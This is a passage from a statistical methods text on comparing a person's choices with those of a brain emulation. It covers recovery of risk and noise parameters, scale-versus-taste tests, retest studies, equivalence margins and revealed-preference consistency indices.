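Olschewski and colleagues compared three ways of assembling 60 pairs of gambles. For the random set, a computer drew the prizes and probabilities without further conditions. The no-dominance set is the published set that includes the two pairs above. It excludes pairs in which one gamble was outright better and pairs whose average payoffs were too far apart. For the switching set, Olschewski and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred gamble changed somewhere between α = 0.2 and α = 2.8. They also spread these pairs over a range of differences in average payoff and variance, so that the set would suit both very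 cautious and very risk-seeking people.

They simulated choosers with α = 0.8 and α = 1.2, and set θ so that about 80% of choices followed the chooser's preference. They simulated and fitted each combination 10,000 times. The figures below average over the two kinds of chooser, except in the second column.

| Set of 60 choices | Range of 95% of α estimates (true α = 0.8) | Average error in α | Errors in α above 0.2 | Average overestimate of θ | Average error in θ |
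|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.24 to 2.33 | 46% | 72% of fits | over 400% | 447% |
| No-dominance | 0.40 to 1.28 | 21% | 42% of fits | over 100% | 168% |
| Switching | 0.56 to 1.07 | 12% | 17% of fits | about 40% | 76% |

An error above 0.2 can push the estimate for a chooser with α = 0.8 past 1, so that a cautious person appears to enjoy risk. With the random set, roughly 35% of the simulated choosers were put in the wrong category.

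The published set had nearly twice the error of the switching set, so sensible-looking criteria are evidently not enough to ensure accurate recovery. Olschewski and colleagues also cite a 2014 comparison by Broomell and Bhatia, in which choice sets that researchers had built by rules of thumb did no better than random ones. That comparison used cumulative prospect theory, a richer model that also describes how people distort probabilities. Olschewski and colleagues expect recovery to be worse in such models, because each added parameter creates another way for a change in one parameter to offset a change in another. Their own figures are therefore close to a best case, especially since they fitted each simulated chooser's choices with the model that had generated them.

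On a measure of how sharply a choice set separates different parameter values, the switching set scored 191, the no-dominance set 86 and the random set 40. A simpler, well-known ten-row list by Holt and Laury, rescaled and repeated six times, did surprisingly well, scoring 172.

The estimates of θ are far worse than those of α in every set. Part of the error is upward bias, which should mostly cancel when the analyst compares two sessions of equal length on the same items. The scatter won't cancel, and with the switching set and a true θ of 0.40, 95% of the estimates lay between 0.10 and 1.64.

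The errors in α and θ were also strongly correlated, at about −0.7 (−0.9 when measured by rank). A fit that overstated the chooser's fondness for risk usually overstated the noise in their choices too. When Olschewski and colleagues added choices, the errors shrank but became more strongly correlated. An analyst who finds a higher α and a lower θ in the emulation session should therefore suspect a single estimation error before concluding that both risk preference and noise have changed.

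### Putting θ on a comparable scale

The correlation arises because α changes the units that θ multiplies. Olschewski and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble that pays 80 or 20 with equal chances. The gamble is worth about 48 for certain to a chooser with α = 0.8 and about 52 to one with α = 1.2. If each can instead take a sure amount two units lower (46 for the first, 50 for the second), then with θ = 1 the first takes the gamble 68% of the time and the second 99%. The second chooser's θ would have to fall to 0.15 to bring that rate down to 68%.

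Suppose an emulation's α has risen from 0.8 to 1.2, but it chooses between options that differ by two units of money as reliably as the person did. The analyst's fit would show θ falling by 85%. The analyst would correctly report a new taste for risk, but would also wrongly report a severe loss of reliability.

Olschewski and colleagues tested four ways of standardising the scale:

- Utility standardisation rescales the expected utilities of all the gambles in the set so that they run from 0 to 1.
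- Outcome standardisation does the same to the prizes, before α is applied.
- Monetary equivalence, which Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur proposed in 2018, converts each gamble's expected utility back into the sure amount that the chooser values equally. θ then multiplies a difference in money.
- Variance standardisation divides the utility difference by the combined spread of the two gambles' utilities.

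The table gives the results for the cautious chooser (α = 0.8) with 60 choices from the switching set.

| Standardisation | Average error in α | Average overestimate of θ | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 35% | 70% |
| Utility | 29% | 12% | 25% |
| Outcome | 15% | 12% | 25% |
| Monetary equivalence | 14% | 12% | 25% |
| Variance | 13% | 10% | 24% |

All four made the correlation between the errors weak and cut the error in θ by almost two thirds. None reduced the error in α, and utility standardisation more than doubled it. The ranking depends on the gambles, and utility standardisation performed best overall with the random set.

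For an emulation, monetary equivalence or variance standardisation looks safest. Under monetary equivalence, both choosers in the example are about two units from indifference, so the same θ gives both the same 68%. Utility and outcome standardisation depend on the highest and lowest values in the whole set, so the analyst could compare θ across sessions only if both used the same gambles. However, Olschewski and colleagues simulated and fitted each chooser under the same standardisation, and a real person's noise might not follow any of the four standardisations.

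### Repeats, and how many choices to ask for

Olschewski and colleagues compared 60 distinct pairs with 15 pairs that each appeared four times. The distinct pairs did as well or better on every measure, even though repeating questions seems the obvious way to measure reliability. The advantage of distinct pairs was larger for θ than for α. Distinct pairs also hold people's interest and leave them fewer earlier answers to remember.

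This result assumes that the fitted model is right. If the model is wrong, repeated items still measure inconsistency. A reasonable baseline session would use mostly distinct pairs and repeat a minority of them, far enough apart that the person has forgotten the first answer.

Studies have estimated individual utility functions from as few as 10 to 20 choices and as many as 180. The simulations support using the higher number. With 180 choices from the switching set, the average error in α is about 5%, and the error in θ is about 40% without standardisation and 14% with it. Estimating θ to within 10% takes about 300 choices, and to within 5% takes about 900.

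At ten seconds a choice, 900 choices would take two and a half hours. That is feasible over several days and takes much less effort than scanning a brain. But tired or bored people choose less consistently, so a person's choices could be noisier than usual in very long sittings. The analyst would then hold the emulation to too low a standard of reliability.

### How an unbalanced list makes noise look like taste

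Economists often measure risk aversion with a price list. One such list has ten rows, each offering a choice between a safe gamble and a risky one. The safe gamble is always an even chance of 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The risky gamble pays 5 or 60 crowns in the first row and improves steadily until it pays 5 or 220 in the last. People usually start with the safe gamble and later switch to the risky one, and economists use the number of safe choices as the measure of risk aversion.

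Suppose the person made three safe choices, and the emulation has the same preferences but answers at random 20% of the time. A random answer is safe half the time, so the emulation takes the safe gamble 90% of the time on the three rows where it prefers it and 10% of the time on the other seven. The expected number of safe choices is 3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.4, which makes the emulation look more cautious than the person. If the person had made seven safe choices, the expected number would be 6.6, and the emulation would look bolder. In general, someone who would make k safe choices without errors makes k + e(5 − k) on average when a share e of the answers is random, so noise moves the expected count towards five.

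In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013) showed that this can create a false finding. Earlier experiments had suggested that people with lower cognitive ability were more averse to risk. Andersson and colleagues recruited a large sample of Danish adults, who took a 20-item reasoning test and completed the list above, on which someone indifferent to risk would make only two safe choices. About a year later, many of them completed a second list, on which someone indifferent to risk would make five safe choices and a moderately cautious person would make more.

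People with higher test scores made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.085) and more on the second (0.129). Among the 793 people whom the researchers could compare on both lists, the correlations were −0.121 and 0.096. All of these correlations are weak, but a stable link between ability and caution should not change sign when the prizes change. We would expect this reversal if low scorers simply made more errors.

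Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, found that using both lists together reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. When their model assumed that everyone was equally noisy, each extra correct answer on the reasoning test was associated with a drop of 0.0088 in the risk-aversion parameter. When they let noise vary with ability, the drop was 0.0065 and no longer statistically significant, while high scorers were clearly less noisy. They conclude that ability is related to noise and not to risk preference. The relationship with noise is well supported, but the lack of one with risk preference is less secure, because the estimate shrank by only a quarter and its standard error hardly changed, so a small real relationship could remain.

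Besides giving each session its own θ, the analyst should choose items that fall evenly on both sides of the person's point of indifference, so that random answers don't shift the overall rate. Balancing the items isn't reliable on its own, because the analyst doesn't know the person's point of indifference in advance and the emulation's may have moved.

### Motives and kinds of noise the design leaves out

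Researchers can recover w and θ accurately from a session and still miss the preference that changed. If every item divides a fixed sum, each dollar given to a poorer stranger also narrows the gap between the two payoffs, so a chooser who wants the stranger to do well behaves like one who dislikes being ahead. Such a session could not show that the emulation had kept the person's dislike of inequality but lost the concern for other people's welfare.

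Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible choices between two divisions. In some of these choices the two divisions have different totals, and in some the chooser can end up with less than the stranger. They compared 526 candidate utility functions. They warn that when a function lacks a term for some motive, its other parameters can absorb that motive and give estimates that are "stable but conceptually misleading". Recovery simulations that generate and fit choices with the same function will not reveal this problem, so the analyst should also simulate choosers with motives that the fitted function omits and check which parameter estimates change.

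Ostwald and colleagues also check model recovery by simulating choices from each rival model and testing whether the analysis can identify the model that produced them. Before the scan, an analyst could do the same for the three noise rules in the previous section, to see whether the planned trials can distinguish them. Short sessions often have too few trials to do so. For example, Stanley and colleagues had people predict one another's choices. A predictor's noise could come from their own inconsistency or from a belief that the other person was erratic, but the researchers fitted a single parameter for both because each series of games was too short to estimate two.

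Parameters other than θ can also be hard to recover. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studied a softmax model in which both the chooser's utilities and their beliefs about the probabilities are unknown. In simulations, choice sensitivity (his name for θ) was estimated precisely, but the beliefs and utilities were not, because believing a prize is likely and wanting it strongly have similar effects on choice. Adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in theory, but for the same total number of choices, it narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1%. Helzner's results are the opposite of those of Olschewski and colleagues because the models and items differ, so an analyst can't assume that a recovery result from one design holds for another.

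Helzner also found that his fits passed a standard calibration test even when they revealed little about beliefs and utilities. Such tests check whether the stated uncertainty is accurate, which it can be even when the intervals are very wide, so the analyst also needs to report their width.

He then applied the method to the 2024 language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raising a language model's sampling temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, comes close to changing only the noise. Each model handled insurance claims and bets on urns with partly unknown contents. Temperature had a structured effect on fitted sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task, and the data did not support one in the other two. It isn't clear whether the method missed a real change in those two, since more randomness in choosing words need not make the final decisions more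 random.

### Adapting the questions to the person

Items that are informative about one person can reveal little about another. The improved pair of money divisions near the start of this section suits someone with w = 0.5, but most people are less generous. Stanley and colleagues found that choosers typically weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. A chooser with w = 1/9 and θ = 1 would refuse the first item 97% of the time and the second 99.7%. After 100 trials, the analyst would know little more than that the person was not very generous.

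An adaptive design chooses each question based on earlier answers. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values for w and θ. Before each trial, a program calculates which candidate item would narrow that range most on average, and presents it. If w probably lies between 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the program might ask whether the person would give up $5 so that the stranger gains $10, since someone with w above 0.5 would tend to accept and someone below it to refuse. The program updates the range after each answer. Olschewski and colleagues cite two such methods, by Cavagnaro and colleagues (2013) and Toubia and colleagues (2013), and present their own switching set as an alternative for researchers who can't run an adaptive design or don't want to make the assumptions it needs.

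Those assumptions need particular care when the session can never be repeated. The program finds the best items for the model it has been given, so if that model omits a motive, the program has no basis for selecting items that measure it. Tailoring the items closely to the person also limits the comparison. If the person has w = 0.5 and the emulation's w has dropped to 0.1, the emulation will refuse nearly every item that was finely balanced for the person, and the analyst will learn only that w has fallen a long way.

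A safer plan combines a fixed core of widely spread items, some repeated, with an adaptive block that makes the estimates more precise. The emulation should answer the same items the person answered, and it can then answer further items suited to its own preferences.

### The smallest change the design can find

Recovery results also set a detection limit, the smallest true change that the comparison would reliably find. Suppose recovery gives w a standard error of 0.10 in each session. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14. At the 5% level, the analyst reports a change only if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 × 0.14 = 0.28. A true change of 0.28 would pass that threshold only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true change must be about 0.40, which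 is 0.84 standard errors above the threshold.

For a person with w = 0.5, the emulation could therefore lose more than half of its concern for the stranger and the analyst would still have a good chance of missing the change. The analyst could count on detecting it only if w fell by four fifths, to 0.10.

The limit is about four times the standard error of one session, which is almost exactly the width of the range that holds 95% of the estimates, so the analyst can read it directly from the recovery results. For α = 0.8 and 60 choices per session, the ranges that Olschewski and colleagues report imply a limit of about 2.1 with the random set, 0.9 with the no-dominance set and 0.5 with the switching set. Even with the switching set, α would have to rise from 0.8 to 1.3 to reach the limit, which is a shift from mild caution to a clear taste for risk.

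Estimates of θ are skewed, so the detection limit is better expressed as a ratio. With the switching set and no standardisation, θ would have to change by a factor of about 16 to be detected. Variance standardisation reduces this factor to about three. With 60 choices per session, an emulation half as reliable as the person would therefore go undetected more often than not.

Quadrupling the trials in both sessions only halves the limit. The emulation session is easier to extend, since an emulation could presumably answer thousands of questions, perhaps restarting from the same saved state so that it never tired. But if the standard error of the emulation's w fell to zero while the person's stayed at 0.10, the limit would drop only from 0.40 to 0.28. Lowering it further would require more baseline trials, so the analyst should first decide how small a change would matter, then add baseline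 trials in simulation until the design can detect it.

These limits allow only for the randomness of individual choices. People's preferences may also vary from week to week, and an emulation that differed from the person by no more than that would not have changed enough to report. The analyst can measure this variation only by spreading the baseline session over several days while the person is alive.

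## Comparing the two sessions

Once the emulation has answered the same trials as the person, the analyst can fit the model to each session. Suppose each session had about 360 trials and each option had four attributes: the chooser's payoff, the stranger's payoff, the gap between the two, and the number of weeks until the money arrives. The table gives hypothetical fitted weights for the person and two possible emulations. Each weight is θ multiplied by a preference.

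| | Own payoff (per $) | Stranger's payoff (per $) | Gap (per $) | Delay (per week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Emulation A | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Emulation B | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.16 | −0.08 |

### Putting the weights into dollars

Emulation A's weights are all 60% below the person's. Extra noise has exactly this effect, so the lower weight on the stranger's payoff need not mean a loss of concern. Dividing each weight by the weight on own payoff cancels θ and gives a willingness to pay, the amount of their own money that the chooser would give up for one unit of the attribute. Other things equal, the person and emulation A would both pay 50 cents for the stranger to get a dollar, 20 cents to narrow the gap by a dollar and 10 cents to get the money a week sooner. Emulation B would pay the same for the last two, but only 12.5 cents for the stranger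 to get a dollar.

Checking which weights differ significantly from zero is just as misleading. Noise shrinks a weight without shrinking its standard error much, so the weight on delay might be clearly negative in the baseline session but indistinguishable from zero in emulation A's session. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that emulation A had become patient.

Willingness to pay has weaknesses of its own. Like any ratio to the money weight, it rises when the emulation merely loses interest in its own money, and it becomes very imprecise when that weight is close to zero. The analyst can at least avoid dividing one uncertain estimate by another by rewriting the model so that it estimates the dollar amounts directly:

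log-odds = m × (change in own payoff + w × change in stranger's payoff + …)

Here m is the product of θ and the weight on own payoff.

### Four models

Four models cover the possible changes. With the weight on own payoff set to 1, a session with K attributes has K parameters: θ and the other K − 1 weights.

| Model | What may differ between sessions | Parameters | With K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Nothing | K | 4 |
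| Only θ changed | θ | K + 1 | 5 |
| Only preferences changed | The K − 1 weights | 2K − 1 | 7 |
| Both changed | θ and the K − 1 weights | 2K | 8 |

One model is nested in another if restricting the larger model produces the smaller one. The first model is nested in all the others, and all the others are nested in the last. Neither of the two middle models is nested in the other.

The third model's fit depends on the unit in which the analyst measures utility. In dollars for oneself, emulation B's θ is 20% below the person's. In dollars for the stranger, the same choices would put it 80% below. "Only preferences changed" therefore means that preferences changed while the weight on the chosen unit stayed the same, which the analyst can't confirm from the choices. The other three models fit equally well in either unit, and the standard test uses only those three.

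### The Swait–Louviere test

Swait and Louviere published the test in 1993. As Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2017), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, describe it, it has two steps, and the second makes sense only if the data pass the first. For two sessions, it works as follows:

1. Fit each session separately and add the two log-likelihoods. This is the model in which both changed.
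2. Fit the sessions together with one set of weights, but let the emulation's θ be some multiple r of the person's. A program can do this by multiplying all the attributes in the emulation session by a trial value of r, refitting, and keeping the r that fits best.
3. Compare these two fits. If sharing the weights makes the fit much worse, conclude that the weights differ and stop.
4. Otherwise, set r to 1, refit, and compare the result with the fit from step 2. If the fit is now much worse, conclude that θ changed.

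A log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the likelihood, is negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. Tossing a coin on 360 trials would score about −250. Suppose the person's session scores −210 and emulation A's scores −245:

| Fit | Log-likelihood | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights and θ | −210 − 245 = −455.0 | 8 |
| Shared weights, free θ | −457.1 | 5 |
| Shared weights, shared θ | −465.3 | 4 |

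The test statistic is twice the drop in log-likelihood. For the weights, it is 2 × (457.1 − 455.0) = 4.2. The test has 8 − 5 = 3 degrees of freedom, or K − 1 in general, because sharing the weights saves that many parameters. If the true weights were the same apart from θ, the statistic would average about 3 and exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time. The observed 4.2 is well below 7.81, so the analyst goes on to test θ. The statistic for θ is 2 × (465.3 − 457.1) = 16.4 on one degree of freedom, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 20,000 comparisons.

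The analyst concludes that the noise changed, with the emulation's θ at about 0.4 times the person's. (As before, a proportional weakening of everything the emulation wants would look identical.)

Leaving θ free in the first comparison is essential. An analyst who compared the separate fits directly with fully shared ones would get a statistic of 20.6 on four degrees of freedom, reject equality, and might well report that the emulation had different values.

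The test also needs at least two attributes. With only one, K − 1 is zero, and any change in the single weight could equally be a change in θ.

### When the weights differ

Suppose that the fit with shared weights and free θ had scored −463.0. The first statistic would be 2 × (463.0 − 455.0) = 16.0 on three degrees of freedom. If the weights are the same, the probability of a statistic at least this large is about 0.001. The data would fail the first test, and the procedure would stop.

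r is the ratio of the two θs only if the sessions share their weights. When they don't, r is a compromise between the ratios for the weights that changed a lot and those that changed a little. For emulation B, it would fall somewhere between 0.2, the ratio for the stranger's payoff, and 0.8, the ratio for everything else. Running the second test anyway would give a statistic of 2 × (465.3 − 463.0) = 4.6, which is just above the threshold but would not show that the noise had changed as well.

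Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012) ran into this problem with real data in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*. They asked 172 people in central Germany to choose between programmes for building wind turbines, then gave them the same five choices eleven months later. With the scale free to differ, the test statistic for equal weights was 75.4. The model had 11 parameters, so the threshold on 10 degrees of freedom is 18.3, and the test clearly rejects equal weights. Liebe and colleagues nevertheless interpreted the fitted scale ratio of 1.08 as a sign that people had learned to choose slightly more consistently.

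Even at face value, the ratio gives little support for learning. Freeing the scale improved the log-likelihood only from −1,444.31 to −1,444.13, a likelihood-ratio statistic of 0.36. The paper reports a t-value of 7.49 for the difference from 1, but that is hard to reconcile with such a small improvement and seems more likely to come from a test against zero.

The eight willingness-to-pay figures were more informative. Only one changed significantly. The amount people would pay to keep turbines 1,500 metres from homes instead of 750 fell from €1.90 a month in the first session to €0.93 in the second. The failed test must partly reflect something other than this change, perhaps the general appeal of the no-cost programme, whose constant moved from −0.30 to −1.41.

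An analyst comparing two sessions can similarly look for the weight that changed, for example by keeping θ free and letting one weight, such as the one on the stranger's payoff, also differ between sessions. If this six-parameter model scored −455.8, its statistic against the separate fits would be 1.6 on two degrees of freedom, and one changed weight would be enough to explain the failure. The analyst could then estimate θ from the other three weights. For emulation B, θ would be 20% lower and concern for the stranger 75% lower.

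This conclusion depends on assuming that the other three preferences stayed the same. The choices would fit equally well if θ fell by 80%, concern for the stranger stayed the same and the other three preferences all became four times as strong. That seems far-fetched for a person, but nobody knows which faults are likely in an emulation. The analyst should also decide in advance which weight to free, since trying each in turn makes it easier to find a good fit by chance. If no single freed weight gives a good fit, the utility function itself may be wrong, and a pooled GARP test can help check that.

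### Borrowing information from other people

When a session is short, analysts often fit many people at once with a hierarchical Bayesian model. A Bayesian fit combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values were plausible beforehand. A hierarchical model estimates how the weights vary across the group and uses that distribution as the prior for each person. This stabilizes the individual estimates and usually makes them more accurate on average, particularly for people who gave few answers.

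The cost is shrinkage: the model pulls each estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when the person's own data are imprecise. For a single weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the person's own data is roughly

group variance / (group variance + squared standard error)

Suppose that in the general population w averages 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The person's session gives w = 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10. The model then puts 69% of the weight on the person's data and the rest on the population average, and reports 0.38. If the emulation's own data give 0.25 with the same precision, the model reports 0.21. The reported drop is therefore 0.17 instead of 0.25, and the analyst is more likely to dismiss it.

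Shrinkage can also make an unchanged preference appear to change. Suppose the emulation still has w = 0.50 but chooses more erratically, so its standard error is 0.20. Its data then get only 36% of the weight in the estimate, which comes out at 0.25. The emulation appears a third less generous than the person solely because its choices are noisier.

A prior that favours small differences between the sessions would pull the emulation's estimates towards the original's, which assumes some of the resemblance the analyst is trying to test. Suppose the estimate of w falls by 0.25, with a standard error of 0.14 on the difference. A normal prior on the difference, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, would shrink the drop to 0.08, while a standard deviation of 0.50 would shrink it only to 0.23. The safest approach is to fit the two sessions separately, or to use a very wide prior on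 the difference and report how the answer changes with its width.

The model also needs a prior for θ. Feit (2009), in *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, gives each person a separate noise level and sets the median person's to 1 to fix the unit. Feit also mentions fixing one person's noise level at 1 and measuring everyone else's against it, which suits this comparison because the baseline session can be the reference. In survey data on personal computer choices, self-described experts chose more consistently and older people less consistently. Feit found that fitting such a model takes more people and more choices from each than commercial market research usually collects. Feit notes that with enough data from each person, an analyst can apply the Swait–Louviere test to individuals without modeling the group, treating each person as a separate data set.

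If the analyst does use a group prior, it has to allow the weights to be correlated across people. A noisy chooser has small fitted weights on everything, so, as Hess and Rose point out, treating the weights as independent of one another means assuming that everyone is equally noisy.

### Passing the test with different preferences

Passing the first test is much weaker evidence of unchanged preferences than it seems. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups of 5,000 people who each made one choice between three options with four attributes. The first group had weights of 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. The second was noisier and had weights of 0, 0, 1 and −1, so it didn't care about the first two attributes. With θ free, the test statistic for equal weights was 0.02 on three degrees of freedom. An analyst would have concluded that the groups had the same preferences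 and that one chose less reliably.

The test didn't detect the difference because the second group's choices were too noisy. If that group had shared the first group's preferences, its weights on the first two attributes would have been only about 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this data.

In the extreme case, the second group chooses at random and has no preferences to compare. Davis and colleagues took a real survey of 318 people about protecting seabirds and compared 68 who seemed to have answered at random with the rest. The test found no significant difference in preferences, with a statistic of 8.34 against a threshold of 9.49 on four degrees of freedom. The model had matched the groups by multiplying the weights of the other respondents by about 0.00000002, and shrinking any set of weights far enough makes its predictions match random choice.

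Emulation A is close to this case. Its score of −245 is only slightly better than tossing a coin, so its choices contain little information about its weights. If it had lost all concern for the stranger, the first test would probably have missed the change. The analyst should therefore report the emulation's own willingness to pay for each attribute, with its margin of error, and not rely on weights from the pooled fit. If the range for the stranger's dollar runs from −10 cents to $1.10, the analyst cannot conclude that the emulation shares the person's generosity.

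*Taste or Scale?* (2026), a simulation study in *Medical Decision Making*, shows the procedure working when the weights are equal. It simulated 500 patients and 500 caregivers with the same weights but different amounts of noise, each making three choices between cancer treatments. The procedure correctly rejected equal scale (statistic 134.1) and did not reject equal weights (7.87). But the simulation never gave the two groups different weights, so it can't show how often the procedure would miss a real difference. The willingness-to-pay figures suggest that it might do so often. Willingness to pay for an extra month of life differed by about 8,000 Canadian dollars between the groups, on treatments costing at most 20,000, and even that difference fell just short of significance.

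### How people compare with their earlier selves

Studies that repeat a choice experiment on the same people show how much change to expect without emulation. Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Swiss adults about paying higher water bills to remove traces of drugs and chemicals from wastewater. They gave the same six choices, each with three options, to 304 of them six months later and 245 after two years. Among the 131 who answered all three surveys, about 63% of choices were the same after six months and 59% after two years. When the first survey repeated a question within a few minutes, about 80% of answers matched.

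People changed about two in five of their answers. Yet for the 304 people retested at six months, the test statistics were 3.5 for equal weights and 0.3 for equal scale, both far from significant. Reversals this frequent are compatible with stable preferences and a stable level of noise.

Their other comparisons are harder to interpret. For the 131 people who completed all three surveys, the test rejected equal weights after six months but not after two years. In four of the five comparisons, the model with equal scale fitted better than the one with free scale. This can't happen if both searches found the best fit, because the equal-scale model is just the free-scale model with the ratio fixed at 1, so at least one search probably stopped too early. An analyst should check for this before trusting the second statistic and, if it happens, restart the search from several values. Brouwer and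 colleagues also used 11 degrees of freedom for a 10-parameter model where counting gives nine, but this doesn't change any conclusion at the 5% level.

The results for willingness to pay were less reassuring. Among the 131, the average amount they were willing to pay to reduce the environmental risk nationwide fell by 25% in six months and then partly recovered, ending 15% below where it started.

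Other retests mostly found stable preferences:

- Rigby, Burton and Pluske (2016), in *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, asked people about a food technology based on stem cells and found stable preferences and consistent choices six months later. People who agreed to the retest had already been more consistent in the first survey.
- Mørkbak and Olsen, in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, had 25 people in Copenhagen choose between bags of apples, with real money at stake, and repeated the experiment two weeks later. About 79% of choices matched, and neither the weights nor the noise differed significantly.
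- Mørkbak and Olsen also summarise a twelve-month retest by Liekens and colleagues. Almost half of the choices changed, but the weights did not differ significantly, while people chose less consistently the second time. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to finding that only θ changed.

Because of the selection effect that Rigby and colleagues found, published retest rates come from unusually consistent people. An analyst who used these rates as a benchmark would expect too much consistency from an emulation of a more typical person.

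The apple experiment shows that a non-significant change can be weak evidence of stability. The estimated premium for red apples rose from 41 to 74 Danish kroner per kilo, an increase of 80%. Mørkbak and Olsen counted this as evidence of stability because the standard errors were 23 and 43. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about 62 kroner to a rise of about 128.

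Another reason not to rely on these studies is that they gave each person between 5 and 12 choices per survey. That is too few to fit a model to each person, so the results describe the average, whereas for an emulation only the change in one person matters. Liebe and colleagues acknowledge that individual changes can cancel out. If half the participants had become more generous and half less so, the average weight would have stayed the same.

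### Testing for sameness

To show that the emulation's preferences match the person's, the analyst has to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and asks whether the data rule that out. In practice, the analyst calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin. (The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end.)

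A natural margin is the amount by which the person already varied from day to day. Suppose the person completed eight baseline sessions on different days, and the estimates of w averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Some of that spread is estimation error. If each session's standard error was 0.08, the person's actual w varied with a standard deviation of √(0.12² − 0.08²), or about 0.09, and would be within about 0.18 of its average on 95% of days. An emulation started from one saved state resembles the person on one day, so 0.18 is a reasonable margin for its difference from that average.

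The average of the eight sessions has a standard error of 0.04. Here are three possible results for the emulation:

| Emulation's standard error | Estimated change in w | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.05 | Within the person's own variation |
| 0.05 | −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.05 | Lower than the person's average, possibly by more than the margin |
| 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.28 to 0.24 | Undecided |

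An ordinary significance test would find no difference in the first and third rows, but only the first row is evidence that the two sessions are the same. The third row has the smallest estimated change but too little data to rule out a large one, so its emulation should answer more trials.

The analyst should fix the margin before seeing the emulation's answers. Eight sessions give only a rough estimate of day-to-day variation, and an unusually changeable person would get a margin so wide that a change within it might have real consequences for the people in their will. It is therefore sensible to cap the margin based on how large a change would matter. The detection limit calculated before the scan shows whether the sessions can be precise enough for that margin.

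θ needs its own margin, again expressed as a ratio. If the person's θ usually stayed within a factor of 1.5 of its average, the emulation's should too, in both directions. With four attributes, the emulation has to pass on three willingness-to-pay values and on θ. Requiring all four to pass means that the analyst needn't tighten the 5% level for multiple tests. It does make a pass harder to achieve, and an emulation that matched the person perfectly could still fail because one of the four intervals was too wide.

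## Checking consistency without assuming a utility function

Every comparison so far depends on the analyst choosing the right kind of utility function. If the emulation cares about something the function leaves out, the effect of that concern will appear as noise in the fit. Revealed preference analysis drops this assumption and checks whether any sensible utility function could explain the choices.

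### What a budget choice reveals

The method works best with budget choices, in which the chooser picks any affordable combination of two goods. Suppose the chooser has 10 tokens to spend on dollars for themselves and dollars for a stranger, and the prices change from trial to trial. In the table, (2, 4) means $2 for the chooser and $4 for the stranger.

| Price of own dollar, stranger's dollar | Bundle bought | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
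|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token, 2 tokens | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 tokens, 1 token | (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |

On the first trial the chooser could have bought (4, 2) with two tokens to spare, so buying (2, 4) reveals a strict preference for (2, 4). On the second trial the same reasoning shows a strict preference for (4, 2). No utility function that rises with money can account for both choices.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to chains of choices. When a chooser buys bundle A, A is directly revealed preferred to every other bundle that cost no more at the time. If A is directly revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is revealed preferred to C. A chooser satisfies GARP if, whenever A is revealed preferred to C, they never buy C at prices where A is cheaper.

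The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains it. As Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, explain, finding such a function for n choices means finding 2n numbers that satisfy n² inequalities. Each choice i gets a utility level u and a positive number λ, the value of an extra token at that choice. For every pair of choices,

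u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i × (cost of bundle j at prices i − cost of bundle i at prices i)

In the example, the term in brackets is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions, so the inequalities require both u₂ < u₁ and u₁ < u₂, which is impossible.

When the inequalities have a solution, they usually have many. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, note that research on revealed preference has mostly tested whether choices are consistent and paid less attention to recovering the preference behind them. A GARP test therefore can't replace the fitted weights if the analyst wants to know how much the emulation cares about the stranger.

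### Measuring the size of a violation

Most people violate GARP somewhere in a long session, so a plain pass or fail isn't very useful. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the violations are. The analyst multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a bundle as affordable only if it fits within the smaller budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which the violations disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 of the 10 tokens, so the conflict disappears once the budgets shrink to 8 tokens, and the CCEI is 0.8. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) explains a CCEI below 1 as overspending, because the chooser pays more than they need to for the utility they get.

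Two other indices measure the same conflict differently. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that together satisfy GARP. The Varian index lets each budget shrink by its own amount and combines the smallest reductions that remove all GARP violations, usually as a root mean square, so 0 means perfect consistency. The last column of the table adds 98 choices that conflict with no other choice.

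| Index | The two conflicting choices | With 98 consistent choices added |
|---|---|---|
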